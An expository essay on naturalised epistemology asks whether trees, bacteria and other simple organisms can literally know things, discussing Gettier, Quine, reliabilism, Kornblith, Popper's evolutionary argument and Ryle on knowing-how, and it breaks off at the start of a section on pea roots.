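# Knowledge in plants, bacteria and other simple organisms

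## What naturalised epistemology asks about knowledge

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, who has it and how they get it. Naturalised epistemology studies knowledge as a natural phenomenon, in a way that is continuous with the sciences, rather than only by analysing the concept. Most epistemologists have taken an adult human as their model of a knower. Some philosophers and biologists think that model is too narrow. They say that a tree knows when winter is coming, or that a bacterium knows how to find food, and they mean it literally, though they do not claim that either is conscious.

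As the days shorten in autumn, a deciduous tree breaks down the chlorophyll in its leaves, draws nutrients back into its wood and grows a layer of weak cells across the base of each leaf stalk. The leaves drop, often weeks before the first hard frost. Someone might say that the tree knows winter is coming. If knowing requires a mind that has considered the matter, this is false. The speaker may only mean that trees like this one shed their leaves at a time that suits the climate, in which case "knows" is a figure of speech and there is nothing to argue about. For the remark to be literally true, the tree's state, or its relation to the coming season, would have to be of the same general sort as a person's when they know something. Whether it is depends on what knowledge is, and philosophers disagree about that even for people.

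### Justified true belief

The usual starting point is a three-part analysis, which Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, set out in order to attack it. A subject S knows that P if and only if:

1. P is true;
2. S believes that P;
3. S is justified in believing that P.

Textbooks often trace the traditional analysis of knowledge to Plato. In the *Meno*, as Rebus Community's *The Analysis of Knowledge* recounts, Socrates says that a correct opinion becomes knowledge only when it is "tied down", meaning that the person can explain why it is correct. The label "traditional" is slightly misleading, because the people who spelled out the analysis were mainly its twentieth-century critics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001).

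Of the three conditions for knowledge, belief is the hardest for the tree to meet. The truth condition is met, since winter does come. Justification is less of a problem than it seems. Most epistemologists accept that people know five and five make ten, though few people could defend that belief, so a knower need not be able to argue for what it knows. But "belief" in this debate means outright belief, something close to having settled a question, and it is hard to see what it would be for a tree to settle one.

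Even philosophers who readily attribute minds to animals set conditions for belief. Ruhr University Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020) reports criteria that the philosopher Albert Newen and a colleague proposed. A frog that snaps at a passing insect does not meet them, because its reaction is automatic. The animal must be able to use the same information in different ways depending on its motivation. If it knows that there is food here, for example, it may eat the food or hide it. The information must also have parts that the animal can handle separately, as when rats learn that a certain food turns up at a certain place and time. A tree that sheds its leaves whenever the days get short enough seems much more like the frog than the rat.

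A few philosophers have argued that knowledge doesn't require belief. The best-known case is Colin Radford's, from 1966. A man called Albert thinks he knows no English history, yet in a quiz he correctly gives the year of Queen Elizabeth's death, along with many other right answers that he takes for guesses. Radford held that Albert knows the date without believing it. Others reply that Albert believes it tacitly, or that he doesn't really know it. Even if Radford is right, his case does little to support the claim that the tree has knowledge, because Albert once learned the date and has plenty of beliefs. Some say that "know" has a weak sense which requires only true belief, but the tree would still fail the belief condition.

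Gettier instead argued that a person can meet all three conditions and still not know. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself gets the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he has never counted them. He had good grounds for his belief, but it was true by luck. Nearly all epistemologists accept that this is not knowledge, and they call any example with this structure a Gettier case.

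The same lesson applies to organisms that merely do the right thing. A tree that lost its leaves to drought a week before a freak early frost would be well prepared for the frost, but nobody would say it had known the frost was coming. One success is very little evidence of knowledge, which depends on how the success came about.

### Knowing how and knowing that

Everything so far concerns knowledge-that, or propositional knowledge, which is knowing that something is the case, such as that food lies ahead. Another kind, knowledge-how, is knowing how to do something, such as swim. A good swimmer may be unable to state any facts about buoyancy or the timing of a stroke, and someone who has read widely about swimming may still be unable to swim.

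The claim that the bacterium in the opening example knows *how* to find food is different in kind from the claim that the tree knows *that* winter is coming, so one may well be true even if the other is false. The first seems easier to defend, since it is not obvious that knowing how to do something requires any beliefs. Intellectualists dispute this. They hold that knowing how to do something is knowing a truth about how to do it, and if they are right, the belief condition applies to knowing how as well.

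### Quine's proposal

The argument so far has relied on what people would say about imagined cases. The American philosopher W. V. Quine proposed a different approach to epistemology. *Epistemology Naturalized* (Quine 1969) describes the old project as an attempt to put science on a foundation of sense experience. The project had two halves. The first was to prove the truths of science from the evidence of the senses, which had been hopeless since Hume, because even a modest generalisation covers more cases than anyone has observed. The second was to translate talk about physical objects into talk about sense experience, using logic and set theory. Rudolf Carnap came nearest to doing this, in 1928. Quine argued that the translation fails too, because a single statement about the world usually has observable consequences only as part of a sizeable body of theory.

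With both halves of the old project abandoned, Quine asked, "Why not settle for psychology?" People receive stimulation at their sense organs and end up with a theory of the world, and he wanted science to find out how. The old objection was that using science to explain how science is possible is circular. Quine thought this objection had lost its point once philosophers stopped trying to prove science from something more certain.

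Quine's naturalised epistemology begins from the stimulation of receptors, "let consciousness fall where it may," whereas traditional epistemology had to begin from what a person is aware of. If something can count as input to a knower without awareness, there is one less reason to rule out knowledge in plants.

Quine's object of study, however, was "a physical human subject" whose output is a description of the world, and plants do not produce descriptions. Dix (2013), in *Living and Knowing*, argues that anyone serious about naturalising epistemology has to treat humans as one kind of knower among many, and to explain the higher cognitive abilities through the lower ones they developed from. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* describes a school that goes further and counts any relation between an organism and its environment as a knowledge relation, with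 or without language. Taken literally, this is much too broad, because a tree struck by lightning stands in a relation to its environment but learns nothing from it. If the word "knowledge" is to apply beyond humans, some condition has to separate knowing from merely being affected.

### Reliabilism

One such condition is reliability. Reliabilists say that a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* treats Alvin Goldman's 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?" as the turning point. Reliabilism is attractive here because the knower need not be aware that the process is reliable, or be able to defend it. In a survey of the literature, Olsson lists as one of the theory's attractions that it could let us ascribe knowledge to higher animals, small children and even certain artificial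 devices.

Reliabilism does not get rid of Gettier cases. In one example, Henry is driving through a county full of fake barn fronts, happens to look at the one real barn, and believes that it is a barn. Good eyesight is a reliable process and his belief is true, yet most philosophers who consider the case say that he was lucky and does not know. Reliabilists have kept refining the theory, and the plain version is best taken as a first approximation.

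An earlier, related theory fits the tree even more closely. In 1973 David Armstrong compared a belief that amounts to knowledge with a thermometer that reliably shows the temperature, an analogy the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records. A tree that responds to day length indicates the season fairly well, much as a thermometer indicates the temperature, but thermometers know nothing. In Armstrong's comparison, the thermometer's reading corresponds to a belief, and the knower is the person who holds that belief. He used reliability to distinguish good beliefs from bad ones and did not intend it to distinguish believers from instruments, so anyone who wants to call the tree a knower must say what it has besides reliability.

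### Kornblith on knowledge as a natural kind

The American philosopher Hilary Kornblith has made the fullest attempt to extend reliabilism beyond humans. In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature*, Kornblith (2002) argues that epistemologists should study knowledge itself, just as chemists studied acids rather than the everyday concept of an acid, and should give much less weight to intuitions about Smith's coins. This approach only makes sense if there is something in the world to study, so Kornblith has to show that knowledge is a natural kind, meaning a category found in nature whose members share properties that occur together reliably enough for scientists to make inferences from one case to the next.

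The evidence comes from cognitive ethology, the study of animal minds through behaviour, mostly in natural surroundings. Ethologists describe ravens that distract a hawk to steal its egg, and piping plovers that lure predators away from the nest. They explain this behaviour by crediting the birds with beliefs and desires, and Kornblith thinks no one has managed to explain it otherwise. In Marshall's interview *On Reflection*, he concedes that an animal that believes something will behave no differently from one that knows it, so belief is enough to explain what an individual bird does. Ethologists bring in knowledge to explain how plovers as a species come to have capacities that let them get by in their surroundings. They look at capacities that reliably produce true beliefs, and call the typical product "knowledge". In the chapter *Knowledge as Natural Phenomenon* (2002), Kornblith insists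 that this is more than a manner of speaking, because knowledge has a causal and explanatory role.

Roth, in a review of *Knowledge and its Place in Nature*, questions what the word "knowledge" adds to an account of animal behaviour. Someone who has watched ravens can predict that they will go after eggs, and it is unclear what is gained by adding that they know something. Roth also points out that water is a kind because of its atomic structure, whereas reliable systems share no physical feature and are grouped by what they do. Kornblith could accept this second point, since he never claimed that knowledge has a shared physical make-up. The first is harder to answer, and it applies more strongly to bacteria than to ravens.

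In *Knowledge, Naturalism, and Cognitive Ethology*, Bermúdez (2006) questions whether ethologists and epistemologists are studying the same thing. Kornblith assumes that animal knowledge is human knowledge without the ability to reflect on one's own thoughts. Bermúdez replies that even unreflective human knowledge draws on forms of logical reasoning that creatures without language cannot perform. He also objects to inferring that an animal knows something because it processes information, an inference that many advocates of plant and bacterial knowledge need.

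If Kornblith is right about ravens, knowledge is not exclusive to humans, but his argument extends it only to animals that have beliefs. He defines knowledge as "reliably produced true belief", and the case for belief in ravens is that their behaviour is so flexible that nothing simpler seems to explain it. No one has made that case for a tree dropping its leaves. Kornblith also calls knowledge an "ecological kind", which "has to do with the fit between an organism and its environment". That description seems to include the tree, since dropping its leaves on time suits its environment very well, but his definition still requires belief. To attribute knowledge to simpler organisms, one must either find something in them that does the job of belief or argue that some knowledge, perhaps knowledge-how, does not require it.

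### The organisms and their abilities

The organisms in question are a mixed lot:

- Bacteria are single cells without a nucleus, mostly a few thousandths of a millimetre long.
- Amoebae are larger single cells that crawl by pushing out parts of themselves.
- Ciliates, also single-celled, swim and feed with rows of beating hairs.
- Slime moulds include species that spend part of their lives as one enormous cell with many nuclei, which spreads over rotting wood as a visible network of veins.
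- Plants have many cells and specialised organs, but they mostly stay where they are and act by growing or by changing their chemistry.

None of these organisms has neurons or language. McGinn's *Bacteria Epistemology* describes a swimming bacterium that has receptors on its surface and whip-like flagella to drive it. It also keeps a record of earlier chemical concentrations, which lets it tell whether it is getting closer to food. McGinn grants that the bacterium has no beliefs and does not reflect, but proposes that we allow ourselves to say it senses, remembers and knows. The dispute is over whether we should describe it this way.

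Memory is the keeping and use of a memory trace, which is a lasting physical change that a past event leaves in an organism and that alters what the organism does later. Learning is a change in an individual's behaviour that comes from its own experience and is not just fatigue, injury or growth. Anticipation is a present change that suits a future condition. These can occur separately. The tree's autumn shutdown looks like anticipation, but it may involve no learning by that tree. It may be purely an adaptation, a trait that natural selection has fitted to some condition of life, in this case to winters that killed or weakened other trees long ago.

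None of the three definitions contains the word "knowledge", and biologists can study all of these abilities without it. Many prefer to speak of cognition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* adopts the psychologist Sara Shettleworth's definition of cognition as the mechanisms by which animals acquire, process, store and act on information. A bacterium might qualify if the definition were not limited to animals, but whether that limit can be dropped is disputed. In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) speak of "cognition wars" and hope to end them with a measurement. They compare the effort needed to solve a problem by random wandering with the effort the organism uses, and take the base-ten logarithm of the ratio, so a score of 2 means the organism uses a hundredth of the effort. They apply this to several cases, including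 amoebae moving along chemical gradients. A high score would show that an amoeba searches efficiently, but not whether it knows where the food is.

### What could count as support

Several kinds of argument and evidence support the claim that such organisms literally have knowledge. Popper's evolutionary argument that all organisms have expectations could show, at most, that an inherited adaptation has something important in common with a human expectation. Conceptual analysis could show that nothing in the meaning of "know how" or "know that" rules out a creature without a mind. Rosen's formal theory of anticipatory systems defines anticipation exactly, but showing that a particular tree or cell meets the definition requires evidence from outside the theory. Studies of molecular memory can establish that a past event left a trace and that the trace changes what the organism does, but this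 doesn't show that the trace is *about* the event. Experiments on anticipation and learning can show that an organism prepares for what is coming or benefits from experience, provided the experimenters have ruled out more ordinary explanations.

Deciding whether a plant or bacterium knows anything takes both a biological experiment to show that it has a certain capacity and a philosophical argument to justify calling that capacity knowledge.

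## Popper's evolutionary argument that all organisms have expectations

Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher of science, held that scientists can refute theories but never prove them. He took much the same view of living things. In a 1989 lecture at the London School of Economics, "Towards an Evolutionary Theory of Knowledge", he claimed that trees and all other organisms know things. His *All Life Is Problem Solving* (1999) contains the lecture and his remarks on the same subject from a 1986 symposium in Vienna.

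Niemann (2014), in *Karl Popper and the Two New Secrets of Life*, traces Popper's interest in biology back to 1936, when he met a group of young biologists at an old windmill in Hunstanton, on the English coast. Niemann thinks the central idea of Popper's biology is that even the simplest life has knowledge and activity.

### From a dog to every organism

Popper declined to start by asking what knowledge is. He started from a proposition he thought almost trivial, that animals can know something. A dog may know that its master comes home from work at about six, and its friends can see that it is waiting. From this he drew nineteen conclusions. The ones that lead to plants are roughly these:

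1. Animals can know something.
2. Knowledge of this sort often has the character of an expectation, which need not be conscious.
3. Expectations are conjectures. They can be true, but they are not certain.
4. Plants have expectations too, and so do all other organisms.
5. Every adaptation to a regularity, whether outside the organism or inside it, is a kind of knowledge.

Popper supports the second step with an experience he had several times. Going downstairs, he nearly fell at the bottom because there was one stair more, or one fewer, than he had expected. He had not been thinking about the number of stairs, and he discovered the expectation only when it failed. He returns to the dog for the third step. The dog may die without ever having been disappointed, but its expectation, though true, was risky because a railway strike could have kept its master away on any evening.

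This is an unusual use of the word "knowledge", since on the traditional analysis nobody can know something false. In Vienna Popper conceded that in ordinary English and German "knowledge" means certain knowledge, but he thought that no such thing exists. In his view people have only conjectural knowledge, and some of it turns out to be wrong. So his claim that all organisms have knowledge is weaker than it sounds. A Popperian expectation is closer to what other philosophers call a belief. It might therefore help to meet the belief condition, which was the hardest one for a tree to meet. But anyone who accepts all five steps still has to say which expectations amount to knowledge in the usual sense. Popper comes closest to doing so when he remarks that much of what we expect must be true, or our species would hardly have survived.

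The fourth step is the weak one. Popper says it is obvious "in the biological and evolutionary sense in which I speak of knowledge", but a sceptic would question that sense. Nothing about plants follows from the fact that the dog has learned its master's hours. Popper gets from dogs to plants by counting as an expectation any state or structure that suits an organism to conditions which may or may not come about. Plants certainly have expectations in that sense, but it remains open whether the dog's waiting and the tree's structure are the same kind of thing or merely share a name.

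Popper was more cautious in Vienna, where he said that flowers that close in the evening "know" something about the alternation of day and night. The printed text puts the verb in quotation marks. He added that flowers do not understand anything but are suitably adapted, and that they close because their tissues expand and contract. Three years later, in London, he used the verb without quotation marks, saying that trees know that they may find water by pushing their roots deeper and that flowering plants know how to attract bees. He did not mean in either place that plants are aware of this. He thought consciousness appeared well after life did, as Manjari Chakrabarty explains in a chapter of Parusniková and Merritt's *Karl Popper's Science and Philosophy*.

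### The apple tree and the rocket

Popper's main example is an apple tree. In autumn, chemical changes prepare the stalks of its apples and leaves for falling. These changes follow the seasons because many generations of the tree's ancestors lived and died through the same yearly cycle. Popper says the tree expects the seasons and has "foreknowledge" of them. But an apple usually falls only when the wind pulls at it. He counts the fall as a response to a momentary event, and compares it with an animal's response to something it perceives.

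The seasonal part of Popper's example is much stronger than the part about wind. A leaf torn off by a gust has not responded to the wind, which only supplied the force to detach a leaf the tree had already prepared to shed. Popper also mentions flowers that open and close as the light or temperature changes. These support his point better, because the plant detects the change and then moves its own tissues. Trees do respond to wind, but slowly. A trunk that the wind often bends tends to grow thicker.

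He adds that the ability to respond to a passing event is itself a long-term adaptation. A flower that closes on a cold evening reacts to that particular evening, using machinery that evolved over many generations.

Expectations can also be false. Popper gives the example of a tree in a rocket whose engines have stopped. Trees are adapted to gravity and use it to grow upright, but everything in the coasting rocket is weightless, so the tree's knowledge of gravity turns out to be, in his words, "gravely mistaken". He needs a case like this because there would be little point in saying that the tree expects anything if, like a stone, it could never be wrong.

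One could object that the tree is not wrong about anything and merely lacks a cue. Plants sense gravity largely through dense starch grains that sink to the bottom of certain cells, and in a coasting rocket the grains do not sink. Popper would presumably say that the mistake lies in a structure that presupposes there will always be a "down". A real experiment from 1806 gives a clearer case. The English botanist Thomas Andrew Knight fixed seedlings to a fast-turning water wheel, and their roots grew outwards and their shoots grew towards the hub, as if outwards were down. These seedlings had a cue, and it misled them. Whether this is misrepresentation, in which an internal state that should match the world fails to match it, depends on why the state *should* match anything, which Popper does not explain.

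### Why inherited knowledge has to come first

Popper gives the example of a goose that sees a fox approaching its flock and gives the alarm. To learn that the fox was there, the goose needed eyes, and eyes are useful only in a world with regular daylight, where some visible things are dangerous and seeing them from a distance leaves time to escape. He thinks the eye incorporates knowledge of all this. No goose could have learned it by looking, because looking depends on it. He concludes that long-term knowledge, like that in the eye, must come before short-term knowledge, like the goose's knowledge of the fox, and that no amount of short-term knowledge could produce it alone. He estimates that about 99 per cent of all organisms' knowledge is inborn, but doesn't say how one would measure this.

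In Vienna, Popper put the point in terms borrowed from Immanuel Kant. Kant had argued that people can make sense of what they observe only if they already have some knowledge, for instance of space and time. He called this knowledge a priori and thought it was necessarily true. Popper agreed that observation depends on prior knowledge. He thought organisms have this "genetically a priori" knowledge before they perceive anything, but that it may be false or incomplete. He notes that a frog cannot see a fly that sits still, even when it is very close.

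This is a convincing argument that no organism starts as a blank slate, but a weaker one that what comes first is *knowledge*. A camera needs a lens before it can take a picture, but nobody thinks the camera knows optics. Popper can call the structure of the eye knowledge only because he already holds that adaptations are knowledge, so he cannot also use the goose as evidence for that view.

This problem is most serious for the origin of life. Popper imagines that someone has made a living thing in a test tube. It would almost certainly die, because nothing has adapted it to a test tube, and its makers would have to at least supply its food and remove its waste. He infers that the first life to survive must have been adapted to its surroundings from the beginning, and must therefore have anticipated that they would stay much the same. But a candle flame also lasts only while its surroundings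 suit it, and it does not anticipate oxygen. Popper himself thinks life may have started millions of times before it happened to arise somewhere it could last. The first survivor was lucky, and only its descendants, after selection had acted on them, could have had adaptations in the biologist's sense.

The same applies to the first eye. Popper takes his account of it from the biochemist Günter Wächtershäuser. An early bacterium began to feed on sunlight, which was dangerous because too much ultraviolet light kills. To survive, it had to sense light and move out of it, and Wächtershäuser argued that the two abilities arose together because their chemistry is closely related. Popper credits this bacterium with a new theory about its environment. But he also says that millions of others died near the surface, and that this one happened to have the right chemical make-up. At that moment it was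 lucky and had no knowledge of sunlight.

In Vienna he also argued that eyes embody the expectation that there will sometimes be light, and that the Mexican axolotl, which he described as genetically blind and growing up in caves, lacks that expectation. But the axolotl is a salamander from the lakes around Mexico City, and it has working eyes. Perhaps he was thinking of the olm, a blind salamander from caves near the eastern Adriatic, or of the Mexican tetra, a river fish with blind populations in caves. The tetra would have suited his argument well, because members of the same species that live in daylight can see. However, the embryos of both animals begin to form eyes, which later degenerate. If eyes embody an expectation of light, then a blind cavefish starts out with that expectation and loses it as it grows.

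### Can homology carry knowledge from brains to plants?

Popper expected people to call this anthropomorphism, and he accepted the label but denied that it was a mere metaphor. Saying that a dog has a nose also describes the dog in human terms, but the description is correct because the two noses are homologous, meaning that dogs and humans inherited them from a common ancestor. Popper proposed that the dog's knowledge is also homologous with ours. He said that homology can hold between organs, between functions and between kinds of behaviour, such as the courtship rituals of closely related birds.

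This argument works for the dog, because humans and dogs inherited their brains from an ancestor that had a brain, and they learn what to expect through much the same mechanisms. It does not work for the apple tree. The last common ancestor of plants and animals was a single cell that lived more than a billion years ago, and the dog's brain and the tree's seasonal chemistry evolved separately. Some of the components are older than that split. For example, plant and animal cells both use calcium ions as internal signals and have related proteins that respond to them. But cells also use calcium in many processes that nobody would call knowing.

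Popper went further and suggested that adaptations are homologous with scientific theories, just as his dog's nose is homologous with his own. This cannot be literally true, since physicists do not inherit theories from their ancestors in the way they inherit noses. Popper seems to have partly recognized the problem, because he remarked in Vienna that living things can take measures that are "functionally similar but not genetically homologous", which fairly describes the dog and the tree.

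So only a similarity of function is left. The lack of homology may matter less than Popper thought, because homology was never the right test. Two of the tiny bones in the human middle ear are homologous with bones in a reptile's jaw joint, but we use them for hearing, not chewing. Octopuses and humans evolved their camera-like eyes separately, yet both can see. If knowledge depends on what a state does for an organism, then a tree could have it without having inherited it from an ancestor it shares with us.

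Popper would then have to say what the relevant function is and show that something in the tree performs it. His answer is that an expectation prepares the organism for conditions that may arise. That fits the dog and the tree, but it also fits a hedgehog's spines, which prepare it for attack.

### Lorenz, Campbell and Plotkin

The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz also connected knowledge with evolution, arguing in 1941 that the inborn forms of thought Kant described are products of evolution. He compared the nervous system to a horse's hoof, which is adapted to the steppe but does not determine what the ground is like. Individuals have such knowledge before experience, though their species acquired it only after experience. Popper objected that, in Lorenz's account, our ancestors learned things by perception and this knowledge then somehow entered their genes, but he admitted that he was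 not sure what Lorenz thought by then. On the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, Lorenz relied on natural selection, which would make his view closer to Popper's than Popper believed.

Donald Campbell, the American psychologist who introduced the term "evolutionary epistemology", at first held a view as broad as Popper's. In 1960 he counted any stored program that adapts an organism to its environment as knowledge, though he allowed readers to take the word as a metaphor when he applied it to simple organisms. He later withdrew this broad usage, calling it "a needless obstacle" to contact with traditional epistemology in a paper published posthumously in Evolution and Cognition (1997). There he reserved "knowledge" for processes that let an organism find things out without its survival depending on the result. His chief example is vision, which lets an animal detect a cliff without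 walking off it. He also includes bats' echolocation and a blind person's exploration with a cane.

Campbell narrowed the definition partly for diplomatic reasons, and he did not prove that a hoof is not knowledge. His definition is still an improvement, because it depends on what the organism does with its adaptation. It is hard to say whether the apple tree meets it. Apple trees shut down for winter mainly in response to cool autumn weather, which is an early sign of harder cold. This lets the tree prepare before a severe frost damages it, which looks like the kind of shortcut Campbell had in mind. But he also thought that each such shortcut involves some trial and error of its own, and a tree that sheds its leaves does not seem to be trying anything out.

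The British psychobiologist Henry Plotkin kept the broad view that all adaptations are knowledge, including a bird's feathers and a moth's camouflage. The philosopher David Papineau (1994), in *Reason not the breed*, a review of Plotkin's book, replied that feathers and camouflage represent reality only in "an extremely attenuated sense". Even if they do represent it, he added, they are not always true, since birds sometimes fail to fly and predators sometimes spot the moth. Popper would have dismissed the second objection, because he expected knowledge to fail now and then. The first is more serious, because a moth's colouring neither changes when the moth lands on a white wall nor makes the moth leave, whereas the tree's autumn chemistry at least responds to something. A defender of plant knowledge would do better to claim that adaptations are knowledge only when an organism uses them to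 detect one thing and prepare for another.

The biologist Richard Lewontin had a more basic objection, to the idea of adaptation itself. He argued that organisms do not simply fit themselves to an existing world, because every organism partly determines what its environment consists of, as beavers do when they build dams. This is a problem for Peter Munz, a follower of Popper's who, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regarded a fish as literally a theory of water. It is less of a problem for Popper, who described adaptation as reciprocal. A beaver can have expectations about a pond it made, and organisms also face conditions they did not make, as the apple tree does in winter.

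### Is a mutation a guess?

Popper meant the word "conjecture" seriously. He thought that evolution and science both work by trial and error, and in a 1972 radio talk he said that the key difference between an amoeba and Einstein is that Einstein consciously criticises his own attempts. One might think that science and evolution differ even before any criticism takes place, because a scientist's conjecture is an attempt to solve a problem and a mutation is not an attempt to do anything.

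Nanay (2011), in *Popper's Darwinian Analogy*, describes how much trouble Popper had with this comparison. Before the 1960s he assumed that mutations are random, and concluded that scientific conjectures are random as well. Imre Lakatos and other philosophers around him argued that conjectures are not random, because scientists adjust their theories in response to earlier objections. Popper came to agree, but he kept the comparison and looked for ways in which mutations might not be completely random either. This led him to entertain Lamarckism, the theory that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives. He sent a paper on this to *Nature*, which rejected it. Nanay finds both versions of the analogy "extremely problematic", the earlier one as an account of science and the later one as biology.

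Nanay thinks a more modest version can be saved. Suppose that an animal 12 feet tall has three offspring, which grow to 10, 12 and 14 feet, and only the tallest survives. Its offspring will vary around 14 feet, so they might grow to 12, 14 and 16. The mutations are still accidental, but they depend on what went before, because each round starts from the survivors of the last. Scientific theories build on one another in a similar way. Nanay does not claim that this similarity explains how science grows, and the similarity is no reason to think that a mutation is *about* anything, as a guess must be.

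Niemann's account of Popper suggests another way out, which is to look for the guesses in organisms' behaviour. He imagines a herd of gazelles, some of which happen to have slightly longer necks. The leaders like leaves from trees and keep taking the herd to them. The long-necked gazelles eat better and have more young, and after some generations only long-necked ones remain. Biologists call it the Baldwin effect when an animal's behaviour changes which genes selection favours. Going to see whether the trees are better than the grass is a trial in a much fuller sense than a copying error is. But Niemann says that the initiative in evolution "always comes from the preferences of the individuals", which is surely too strong, since a mutation that protects a bacterium from an antibiotic can spread whatever the bacterium prefers. According to Nanay, Popper himself soon saw that the Baldwin effect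 was not general enough for his purposes. It also applies less well to trees than to gazelles, because trees can at best send roots into one patch of soil or another.

A third defence is mathematical. *Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference* treats evolutionary change as a form of reasoning from evidence. Bayes's rule says how the probability of a hypothesis H should change when some evidence E comes in:

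P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E)

The simplest equation for natural selection has the same form. If a variant makes up a share *p* of a population and leaves *w* offspring on average, while the whole population averages *W*, its share in the next generation is *p* × *w* / *W*. The shares behave like probabilities, and reproductive success corresponds to fit with the evidence, without anyone having to intend the variants as guesses.

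The paper acknowledges that most Bayesians think probability theory describes only the inferences people make, and it presents this as a flaw in the usual view. But an equation cannot settle whether selection is inference. The same formula describes how each savings account's share of someone's total changes when the accounts pay different rates of interest, and the accounts are not inferring anything. Even if selection is a kind of inference, it changes the shares within a population, while a single apple tree keeps the genes it started with.

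### Does the tree know, or only its lineage?

An apple tree inherits the ability to drop its leaves and does not learn it from the winters it lives through. The lineage changed in response to winter, as some trees died and others left seedlings. Munford (2024) points out in *Epistolution* that no individual can experience its own failure to survive, or a different rate of reproduction. These happen to populations. Munford, who draws heavily on Popper, grants that selected genes embody "a form of knowledge", but he does not count a response as learned if the genes already specify it.

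Other papers make a similar division. *How Was Nature Able to Discover Its Own Laws—Twice?* credits nature with discovering physical laws, which simple organisms exploit "without those life forms even knowing that such laws exist". *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information* quotes Darwin's definition of instinct, which includes the condition that the animals act without knowing the purpose of what they do. This condition does not rule out all knowledge, since a bird that does not know why it builds a nest may still know how to build one.

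One reply on Popper's behalf is that an organism can know something it did not itself find out. A person who reads in a book that lead melts at 327 °C knows it, though somebody else did the measuring. In the same way, each tree might know what its lineage found out. The comparison is imperfect, because the reader took the fact in and could have doubted or forgotten it, whereas the tree simply grew that way.

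The rocket example supplies a better reply. When the tree's expectation about gravity fails, that tree has no direction to grow in, while the rest of its lineage is still on Earth and as well adapted as ever. Likewise, an apple tree that drops its leaves a month too early loses a month of sunlight itself. If the mistakes are the individual's, it is reasonable to say that the expectation is too, however the individual came by it. One could still deny that an expectation is knowledge if the organism did nothing to acquire it. The American philosopher Fred Dretske held a similar view, requiring that the individual itself must have learned.

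## Whether a plant or a bacterium can know how to do something

Knowledge-how seems easier to ascribe to simple organisms than knowledge-that, because it may not require belief. People say that a newborn knows how to suck without meaning that it has beliefs about milk. If a bacterium keeps reaching food, perhaps it knows how to find food, whether or not it believes anything.

Cath (2019) splits the traditional view of knowledge-how into two claims in *Knowing How*: that it is not a kind of knowledge-that, and that it is some kind of ability or complex disposition. Anyone who wants to credit bacteria with knowledge-how needs both claims. If knowledge-how is not knowledge-that, it may not require belief, and if it is an ability, a bacterium might well have it.

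### Ryle's regress

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) argues for the traditional view. He imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. No list of truths would make him a good player. Conversely, a witty person may be unable to give a single rule for making jokes, as Ryle (1949) notes in *The Concept of Mind*.

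Ryle's target was what he called the "intellectualist legend", the doctrine that to act intelligently is first to consider some truth about how to act and then to put it into practice. His main objection is that this leads to an infinite regress:

1. Suppose that nobody can do anything intelligently without first considering, intelligently, a truth about how to do it.
2. Considering a truth is itself something people do, and they can do it intelligently or stupidly.
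3. So to consider that truth intelligently, a person would first have to consider another truth, about what to consider.
4. The same goes for that other truth, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin.

According to the legend, a man who sees someone drowning must call a suitable maxim to mind before he acts. He knows thousands of maxims, and it takes good sense to think of one about rescue. If good sense always came from considering a further maxim, he would never act. Hertzberg (2023) gives a more everyday example in *Acting Automatically*. Someone following instructions must already know how to use a screwdriver, and if every skill needed its own instructions, there would be no end to the instructions needed.

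Ryle's critics reply that people can act on what they know without considering it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reports an example from the philosopher Carl Ginet. A man leaving a room automatically turns the knob and pushes, which shows he knows that the door opens that way. If knowledge-that can guide action like this, the regress never starts. Modern intellectualists therefore tend to talk about mental states that guide an action rather than a prior act of thinking. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* objects that this assumes the sort of inner state that Ryle was questioning.

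Even if Ryle's argument succeeds, it shows only that intelligent action does not always begin with considering a truth. This gives limited support to the idea that bacteria know how to do things, because it leaves open whether a creature that knows no truths at all could know how to do something. The skilled people in Ryle's examples know plenty of truths, and he allowed that learning all but the simplest knacks takes some intellectual capacity. He says he could not have learned the breaststroke without understanding the lessons.

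### The clock and the seal

Ryle also denied that reliable performance is enough. A good clock keeps time and a well-drilled circus seal gets its tricks right, but we do not call either intelligent. In Ryle's words, to be intelligent is "not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them". A skilled person is ready to notice and correct lapses, and to build on what worked.

He separates skills from mere habits on the same grounds. In a habit, each performance copies the one before, but a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark tests things as she goes and tends not to repeat her mistakes. Skills also show themselves in many ways, unlike the brittleness of glass, which shows itself only when something hits the glass and it breaks. To tell whether a soldier hit the bull's eye through skill or luck, we would want to know whether he still gets close when the wind rises or the target moves,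 whether his misses get closer to the centre, and whether he can advise the man next to him.

An organism that can't give advice could still show three of these marks of know-how:

1. It succeeds across varied conditions.
2. It corrects its errors.
3. It improves with experience.

These are marks of know-how, not a definition. Ryle thought that no single sign settles whether someone can shoot, but that a modest assortment of performances usually does. Correction alone is weak evidence, since a thermostat corrects departures from a set temperature. Improvement alone is weak evidence too, since the seal presumably got better during its training. Ryle therefore distinguishes drill, which produces performances that need no intelligence, from teaching, which produces someone who can judge their own performance. He probably underestimated seals, because balancing a ball on the nose takes constant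 adjustment that a fixed routine could not provide.

Knowing how to do something can't strictly require continuing improvement either. Most adults stopped getting better at walking along pavements decades ago. Ryle counts such walking as habit, but it would be odd to say they no longer know how to walk.

### The roots of a pea

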